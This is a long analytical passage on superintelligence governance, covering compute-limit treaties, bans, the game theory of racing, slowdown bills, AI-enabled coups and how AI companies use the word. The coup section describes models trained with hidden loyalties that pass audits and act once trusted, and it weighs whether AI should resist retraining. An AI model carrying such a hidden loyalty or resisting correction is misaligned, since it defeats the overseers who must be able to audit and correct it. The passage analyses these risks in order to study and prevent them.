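To enforce this, governments would find the world's AI chips and keep them in monitored sites. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in one of these sites. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top speed would need roughly two to four years to reach 10^24 operations. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the monitored chips, and members could sanction violators and, if necessary, disrupt the offending project.

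The treaty would also ban research on more capable general AI, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train it. Scher and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve in about four years what takes 10^26 today. A single discovery can bring a faster gain. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven at once. The coalition would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the banned research.

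The result is much broader than the statement suggests. People could keep using models like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and would lift it after alignment researchers had built a years-long record of success. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist.

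*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI paper, distinguishes the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do so. It uses the term "Off Switch" for the monitoring, law and institutions that would let governments halt development if they chose to. A government that doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument could still want one. Barnett and Scher judge that the Off Switch path carries a low risk of war and loss of control, while an American national project and a standoff based on sabotage would each carry a high risk of war.

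### Where a legal line could go

A prohibition has to stop a project before it produces a superintelligence, so inspectors need something they can check beforehand. The main candidates are the size of the training run, the model's measured abilities, and the automation of AI research.

| Line | When inspectors can check it | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during training | Better algorithms, gains from letting a finished model think for longer, and new methods that need few chips | Large models with no dangerous abilities |
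| Measured capability | Mostly after training | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Perhaps models already in use |
| Automated AI research | During the research, with access to the company | Automation in small steps, and rapid progress by human researchers | Ordinary coding assistants |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, defines superintelligence mainly by capability. It would outlaw AI with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks. A second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition describes AGI, since the AI only has to match people, and only across a "broad range" of tasks. It also doesn't specify which humans, so a court would struggle to decide whether the models of 2026 were already illegal.

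The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the leading companies would be breaking the law on the day the bill passed. It is debatable whether the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would depend entirely on how the term is defined.

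Compute is the only candidate that inspectors can measure in advance, and a compute limit stays meaningful only if it keeps falling or research stops. To hold capability constant at MIRI's estimated rate of progress, a limit of 10^24 would have to drop to about 10^23 after two years. Scher and colleagues are right that a compute limit needs research restrictions beside it. But an enforceable ban would apply well below the level of superintelligence and would stop some ordinary AI too, which weakens the case for endorsing a ban because it would leave ordinary AI alone.

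### Whether any state would agree

The most common objection is that a country that stopped would give the lead to one that continued. After the statement appeared, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test the objection with a game between two states. Each either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which makes it faster but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. The last quantity, σ, stands for uncertainty about what building a superintelligence would take; the lower it is, the more surely the faster state wins.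 If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1

Q is the rival's chance of winning if both states do the same thing. For two equal states with W = 1, so that losing is worth nothing, and σ = 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Under the formula, a state should keep to the pause if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. This threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning.

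Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". The ranges of C below come from their formulas, with the same values of W and σ.

| World | What happens | Equal rivals | Leader has a 90% chance if both do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
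| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

For equal rivals, the broad middle range is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. When one side is well ahead, the follower is the obstacle, because a pause by the leader is the follower's one chance to overtake. If the United States leads, an American government that wants a moratorium has to worry more about how seriously China takes the danger than about its own willingness to stop.

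The thresholds look low to anyone who thinks C includes human extinction, but they are sensitive to the assumed risk. If a government expects the same gain in speed but only a 5% risk, the threshold for equal rivals rises from 1.6 to about 6.8. The model also favors the moratorium by assuming that when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win with a perfectly safe superintelligence. That fits a pause that ends with the control problem solved, but not a permanent ban. Because each state just picks a strategy, the model can't show whether a state could verify its rival's promise to pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that self-interest may not be enough without verification.

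They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite as indicators the open letters of 2023, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of these date from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The indicators show that concern had spread, but none measures how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat, which is what C stands for. Two of the seven co-authors also work at FLI. The paper establishes that racing isn't always the rational choice, but it gives little reason to think that the United States and China are already above the threshold.

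### Proposals to slow down instead

Other people want to slow AI development without prohibiting superintelligence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the Off Switch, this would make it possible to slow down and leave the decision about whether to do so for later.

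Dario Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would matter most in a fast takeoff, because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If that time starts at three months and halves with each generation, ten generations take about six months. With a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations, they take 24 to 33 months. If each generation already took a year, the same wait would make little difference. Research would continue with older models during the wait, and a company might avoid the rule by releasing many models, each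 only a little stronger than the last.

California legislators introduced similar rules in December 2026. Their bill, SB 27, would make the largest developers wait before using a new model for AI research, and would cap the share of their computing that goes to such research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* and think that, optimistically, it might provide an extra year or so. Their main criticism is again of the threshold. Both rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a new model just under that size could already be better at research than the older, larger ones the law would allow. Companies could also leave the research to start-ups, which the rules don't cover. The rules would take effect in April 2027, a month before Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher.

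David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves, Axios reported in December 2026. The charge fits the risk assessments and resident evaluators, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a new competitor can. It fits the waiting period less well, because waiting would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which in November 2026 was arguably Anthropic. A more serious problem is that Chinese companies wouldn't have to wait. Three 75-day waits would total more than seven months, enough to use up the American lead that the AI Futures Project estimated in August, although research with older models would save part of that. Amodei had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez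 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

### Congress and the courts

The Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, whereas the FLI statement allows for an end to the ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and send violators to prison for up to 20 years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and might accept a pause of several years. Marcus (2026) nonetheless opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country. The bill does make it American policy to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect without them.

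Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless endorsed it. In a Senate speech on December 1, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that Sanders acknowledged the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His reasoning is close to MIRI's argument that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a ban.

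A group of nonprofits is trying to halt development of the most advanced models without new legislation. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They are asking the court to block that development under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. The warnings are awkward for the defendants, but most concern future systems, and a judge would have to decide what they prove about the companies' current business. An order would bind only the five defendants, and the judge would still have to define which models count as the most advanced.

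## AI-enabled coups and control by a small group

A treaty or court order would settle who may build the most powerful AI, but not who gives it orders. Arguments for racing or deterrence mostly treat the winner as a single actor, such as "the United States" or "China". *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research nonprofit Forethought, focuses on who holds power within a country. It argues that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, because they would no longer need many others to help them.

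Davidson had mainly studied takeoff speeds before turning to coups, according to episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). His report with colleagues on coups concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills most useful for taking power, such as strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", since a system could meet it and still be bad at unrelated tasks. Davidson and colleagues took seriously the possibility that developers would build such AI within a few years. They expected it to give an advantage to heads of state, senior officials or the leaders of AI projects, and they wanted safeguards in place before it was built.

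### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers to arrest opponents, collect taxes and run power stations, and these people can refuse. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, many officials ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed in three days.

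A plot that needs many people is also harder to keep secret. If each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of giving it away, it stays secret about 90% of the time with 10 people, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. Plotters choose their confidants carefully, so their real odds of keeping the secret are better. They also don't need everyone's consent, because many soldiers wait to see who is winning, but they have always needed some people to act and most of the others to stand aside.

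Researchers have similar power inside an AI company. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff protected a chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him, so their power doesn't always restrain leaders. Still, a leader whose research is done by AI could ignore such a threat, and fewer people would know what the company was doing.

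Amodei makes the same point about dictatorships in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Dictatorships depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be, but AI need not have those limits.

### Three ways to do without them

One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues identify is AI openly loyal to a single leader. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person, perhaps citing an emergency or a foreign threat. Each replacement might be legal and save money, but the danger comes once the leader has replaced everyone whose refusal to obey could stop a coup.

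Another risk is hidden loyalty. Someone who helps build a model could train it to serve them secretly, so that it passes its tests and acts only once it is in a position of trust. If AI systems build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Auditors might miss the loyalty because they can't read a model's goals directly. The plotter would not need to hold public office or control the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the military did not intervene.

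The last is exclusive access. During a fast takeoff, the strongest AI might exist only inside one project, where a few people could use it without anyone else knowing. They would have superhuman help with strategy and hacking, while the courts, the press and most of the government would have much weaker models. This resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, except that the group would hold it over the rest of its own country.

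The proposed safeguards follow from these factors:

- Developers and governments should set rules that AI must not help with a coup, and government AI should follow the law rather than one person's wishes.
- Independent experts should audit models for hidden loyalties, and projects should have security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with them. Governments should buy critical systems from several suppliers.
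- Projects should share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies and disclose what their models can do, so that no small group has sole use of them.

Davidson and colleagues think leaders have good reason to agree to this early, because none of them knows who will be able to stage a coup and any of them could be its victim. That reason weakens once one project is clearly ahead, and by then its leaders are the people whose agreement matters most.

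If the argument is right, who controls superintelligence within a country matters as well as which country builds it first. An American lead protects Americans only if the people in command can't turn the system against them, which depends on who could refuse an order or switch the system off. Katzke and Futerman had warned that winning the race might end American democracy, and the three risk factors explain how that could happen. Nuclear deterrence is the main obstacle to using superintelligence against another great power, but it would not prevent a coup, because a country can't defend itself against one by threatening its own capital with nuclear weapons.

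### One project, several companies or an international body

Who could refuse depends partly on how many organisations build the most advanced AI, and who owns them.

| | Risk of a coup | Race | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Highest, since the strongest AI and the army are under closely linked command | Less at home, perhaps more with China | One project to supervise, but a stronger political push to beat China |
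| Several competing companies | Lower while they stay close together | Most at home, though regulation can reduce it | More projects that could fail, but also more outside scrutiny |
| An international body | Lower if members can really block one another | Least if China joins | Easier to agree on a pause, but one design error affects everyone |

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the first two options in detail. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and the motive to expose a hidden loyalty. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would work more closely with the government than any of several companies could, partly because the president has limited time. Aschenbrenner's government project would make a coup by a chief executive less likely, but only by giving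 more power to people who already command the military.

The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project has fewer systems to defend but gives thieves more reason to attack it.

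Each additional company adds another chance for something to go wrong. If each of five has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Competition can also reduce the risk, because companies scrutinise their rivals' models and publish safety research to look responsible. The Forethought researchers thought regulation could probably contain the worst effects of racing between Western companies. By September 2026 this looked less certain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and wrote that some of the coordination needed to slow it would require government support.

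Competition protects against a coup only if no project gets too far ahead. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The project could also be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold a year, rivals could get models about a year behind the leader's best, but if it grew tenfold a month, they would be only a month behind. The rule therefore limits the gap in capability even during a fast takeoff, when a fixed delay of a year would be useless. However, more organizations would then hold powerful models, which spies or terrorists could steal.

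The researchers tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they could easily be wrong. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it much higher might reasonably accept more risk of a coup in return for closer supervision. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. One compromise is a central project that is limited to initial training and safety tests and must then let several companies adapt and sell the models.

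An international body would spread control across governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a research note that includes a draft treaty, tentatively finds such a project feasible and desirable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a large enough intelligence explosion could make the first project to build AGI a de facto world government, or in Bostrom's terms a singleton. If the international project came first, its design could matter a great deal, because its voting rules would then be something like a world constitution.

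In an interview for Forethought, Hadshar discusses one possible model for an AGI project, the satellite consortium Intelsat, which treated a strategic technology as commercial infrastructure. When it began in 1964, the United States had 61% of the votes, but major decisions also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5%, so the partners could block them by acting together. An AGI project could copy this rule, but it would be hard to enforce if all the data centres were in America and under American guard, because the United States could take them over. Partners would also need some physical control, such as data centres in several countries or chips that stop working unless several members keep authorising them.

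A coalition without China would still be racing China, and might alarm it more than a single American company does. The international proposals are also less developed than the others. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of them as work in progress that the researchers don't currently plan to continue.

### Whether a coup would need superintelligence

To replace a soldier or an official, AI only has to do the job obediently, at a reasonable price, and about as well as an ordinary person. Broad automation would therefore be enough for the first risk factor. Surveillance might require even less capable AI. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million, together roughly one for every 60 people. AI could do much of their reading and listening.

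Replacing an army would still take time. A government would have to build millions of machines that worked reliably outdoors among people trying to disable them. The public could see most of this happening, although each step might look reasonable. A government also might not need to replace the whole army.

Exclusive access depends much more on superintelligence. A few people with slightly better AI advisers than everyone else would be unlikely to overpower a state, so the AI would need to be far ahead in the skills that matter and the group would need to keep it to themselves. Hidden loyalty falls in between, because the AI must be good enough for others to trust it with weapons or important networks, and to recognise when to act, but it need not surpass everyone. People who expect a slow takeoff should therefore worry most about loyal AI gradually replacing people in government, while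 those who expect a fast one have more reason to worry about what happens inside the leading company.

### Whether rivals would check each other

Rival companies can test each other's released models for strange behaviour, but they can't test models that a company keeps internal. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep more of their strongest models internal. Companies also can't resist an army. They depend on the government for contracts and permits, and a president who wanted loyal AI could take business away from companies that refused to supply it.

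Buying from several suppliers gives more protection, but it doesn't work automatically. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's robots, and one company's robots have a hidden loyalty. The other two-thirds could stop them, but only if someone with authority noticed in time and ordered them to fight. If they waited for instructions, they would be like the troops who stayed in barracks during past coups.

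Foreign governments have a strong interest in stopping a group that might go on to dominate the world, but much less ability to reverse a coup in a nuclear-armed country. Amodei warns that the world could split into rival autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where none can conquer the others but each represses its own people. Competition between states could prevent a single world ruler without protecting people from their own rulers. It might even help a would-be dictator, who could cite foreign rivals to justify acquiring an army that never disobeys.

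### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If the danger comes from losing people who can refuse, one remedy is to build AI that can refuse orders too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. A court or legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to seek legitimate oversight. He would also ban domestic use of the weapons.

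This would help most against a leader who gave a plainly illegal order. In a real constitutional crisis, both sides often claim to be acting lawfully, and the AI would have to judge which was right. An elected leader might also have changed the law before giving the order.

AI soldiers would also be less varied than human ones. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has an independent 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order. The chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 38,000. If they were replaced with 100 copies of one model that had a 10% chance of refusing, the copies would all make the same decision, so the chance that all of them obey would be 90%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the actual contrast is less extreme, but a government that relied on a single model would still depend heavily on one judgment. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety.

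Preventing coups also conflicts with preventing loss of control. Developers need to be able to correct an AI that has learned the wrong goals, but someone planning a coup may be able to use the same ability to retrain it to obey them. An AI that resisted all retraining would prevent this, but it would be dangerous because developers couldn't correct it if its goals were wrong. A reasonable compromise is for the AI to refuse to take part in an apparent coup without trying to fight it, and for any change to its rules to require approval from several independent bodies.

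This approach moves power to whoever writes the rules, and even more to whoever can change them. That could be much safer than leaving it with a commander if the rules are public and no one can change them alone. If a company or ministry can rewrite them in secret, the refusals protect only against people outside it. A court with an off switch would also gain power, but of a less dangerous kind, because it could stop a weapon but not aim it.

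### What laboratory leaders wrote about their own power in 2026

In January, Amodei ranked AI companies as a source of danger behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that lead in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, he wrote, but they could use their products to brainwash millions of users, and ordinary corporate governance is probably not adequate to control them. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, spread propaganda through their products, or let single individuals use large amounts of computing without accountability. The last promise would address exclusive access. In February, he told an interviewer that he was uncomfortable with power concentrating in this way "almost overnight, almost by accident",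 as Fortune (2026) reported. In his June essay on policy, he doubted that it was safe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies, and compared the danger from companies to the East India Company, which once governed much of India.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a choice between a "small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way, and wrote that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. In another post that month, he wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. He repeated his worry about control by a few companies or people in an August interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

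Altman's main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he doesn't offer competing providers as the alternative to concentrated power. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that many companies and countries should be able to build AI and hold power. Access to good AI can help people find security holes, check official claims and defend themselves in court. Amodei wants anyone facing government action to have AI as capable as the government's. But customers can't veto what a company does with a model it hasn't released, and the company can cut off their access.

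Amodei offers two more specific checks on his own company. One is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust would eventually be able to choose most of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The other is Anthropic's promise in September to embed outside evaluators among its staff. The evaluators can report misuse, which makes a secret plot harder, but they have no power to stop it.

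In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that the industry should not be left to police itself, and that people should stop entrusting so much power to Amodei, whose company was winning the commercial race. Amodei's request for binding regulation partly answers this objection. But he also wants democracies to gain military predominance through AI, which would put some of the most powerful systems ever built under the control of governments he thinks might misuse them. His proposals for courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons would therefore need to take effect before the weapons are in use.

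## How AI companies use the word

AI companies working on superintelligence mean different things by the word. Some of their documents describe superintelligence as a danger that governments and researchers should prepare for, while others describe it as a research goal or a product. The table compares six uses with Bostrom's 2014 definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

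| Company | What the word names | Does it meet Bostrom's definition? | What the company used it to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A danger | Roughly | Safety research, hiring, and a request for international inspections |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | A research goal and the only planned product | Not defined | Hiring, and selling nothing in the meantime |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A research goal | Not defined, except as beyond AGI | Aiming past AGI, and reassuring the public |
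| Alibaba, 2025 | The last stage of a business road map | Roughly | Spending on data centres |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A set of specialised products | No, by design | Hiring, and building its own models |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Mostly a product | The product need not, but the self-improving AI that Meta warns about would | Spending on data centres, open release, and requests for looser rules |

### How OpenAI's use changed

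OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, defined superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It said that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. "Most" is a weaker standard than Bostrom's "virtually all", though OpenAI's bar for AGI was already high.

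OpenAI's founders wanted an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing. Leading developers would also coordinate, perhaps by agreeing on a maximum yearly rate of progress. Below the threshold, companies would need no licences or audits. This would have left OpenAI's then-current products unregulated, which suited the company, but it also follows from the belief that the serious danger comes from much stronger systems. They rejected a ban because they thought even a global surveillance regime might fail to enforce it.

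Two months later the company announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control such systems. Aschenbrenner contributed to the announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that the company chose the word superintelligence over AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. That choice shaped the research, because developers were training models partly on people's judgments of their answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and check it by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. The team would then run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*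 (2023) that the deadline was mid-2027.

The announcement also advertised jobs and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had routinely refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

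The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of its total by the fourth year, and 5% would be about 0.6%.

By 2025 Altman was writing about superintelligence mainly as something to look forward to. In a January post quoted by TIME, he wrote that OpenAI was aiming beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but did not define that sense. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, Altman (2025) declared that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far less strange than people might expect. The essay also calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, which *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* interprets as part of an effort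 to persuade. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as expecting superintelligence to be "hugely positive". The 2023 announcement had listed human extinction among the possible results. Altman still warns about control by a few companies, so he has changed his emphasis more than his stated beliefs.

### Safe Superintelligence and Alibaba

A month after leaving OpenAI in 2024, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In its launch statement, the company named safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, so that ordinary product cycles would not distract its researchers, but it did not define superintelligence. With nothing to sell, the company depended on the idea to attract staff and investors, and it raised $1 billion within three months. The plan is also, in effect, an argument for secrecy, since outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

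Alibaba used the word to support its spending on AI. In a speech in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point. He set out three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu said that Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it already planned to spend on AI infrastructure over three years. Alibaba rents out computing power, so its road map towards more capable AI is also a forecast of demand for its services. The road map is not Chinese government policy, and China's main policy documents don't mention superintelligence.

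### Microsoft's "humanist" superintelligence

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, starts from a conventional definition, in which AGI matches people at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, then proposes to build something else. "Humanist" superintelligence would consist mostly of systems for particular fields, with limits on how much they can do on their own. His main example is a medical program that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. (The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines.)

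A program that far outperforms people only at diagnosis is a savant, as defined in the first chapter. Suleyman's forecast for "medical superintelligence" is more modest than that, because he promises "expert level performance" at diagnosis, which by itself isn't superhuman.

The narrowness is meant to make the systems safer. Suleyman writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a general system that keeps getting smarter. But he also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, work and manage their lives, and Microsoft could hardly build that without a general model. The model would then be limited by rules, which a company can relax, rather than by its abilities.

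*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted what Suleyman's unit could build. Microsoft formed the new team after renegotiating that contract, which explains the timing better than any discovery about superintelligence does. Suleyman's essay, like OpenAI's in 2023, ends by inviting researchers to apply. It offers them a distinct aim, which *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) describes as putting human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman admits that less careful developers might move faster and thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent that.

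### Meta's "personal" superintelligence

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence is "now in sight" but doesn't define it. He describes an assistant that knows its user well, helps with personal goals and friendships, and works through glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. People might find such an assistant very useful even if it were no smarter than a capable human one.

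The letter came while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and put Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, at the centre of its AI work. In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". Between that month and October, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $115 billion to $135 billion.

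Meta has used the concept to argue both for and against open release. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open-source AI necessary to keep power out of a few companies' hands (Fortune, 2025). A year later he wrote in his letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In August 2026 he cited the danger of concentrated superintelligence as a reason to resume open releases, starting with Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a personal computer. The concept can support either policy because superintelligence would make both misuse and monopoly more dangerous.

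The August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, also uses the word in two senses. The first is a system that everyone will own, which plans recipes, watches its owner exercise and teaches any subject. The second, which Zuckerberg fears, is a system that improves itself until it has more intelligence than everyone else combined. The second would easily meet Bostrom's definition, but the first could do everything the essay describes without meeting it.

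### Whether individuals or central bodies should hold it

Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want conflicting things. He would rely on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. For Meta, alignment therefore means that an agent shares its user's goals within legal and safety limits. Meta considers it most dangerous for a laboratory to keep its strongest models for itself.

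This reasoning supports a list of requests to government. Meta would give officials copies of new models still in training, so that they could find and fix security holes early. In return it wants no fixed review period, because Zuckerberg thinks that even a month's delay could make America lose its lead. He also wants faster construction of power plants and data centres, continued controls on chip exports, and fewer restrictions on training data and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

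The balance works best when both sides use the same tools in the same contest, as lawyers do. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a defender's AI doesn't automatically cancel an attacker's. Suppose a billion people have capable agents, one in ten million of them tries to make a dangerous pathogen, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is about 63%. Zuckerberg replies that such attacks have been rare although the means have existed for decades, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. He therefore relies on material controls as a central safeguard, not on balance alone. He also says Meta would adjust its strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but OpenAI's founders had argued in 2023 that where extinction is possible, people "can't just be reactive".

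Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power. Goodman (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that superintelligence for all is impossible if a few companies monopolise the computing it runs on. Four of Meta's competitors reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing. Zuckerberg's own case for security supports the point, since he expects the police and military to beat criminals by running the same models on more computers. By that reasoning, someone using the free version could not compete with a company that has a data centre.

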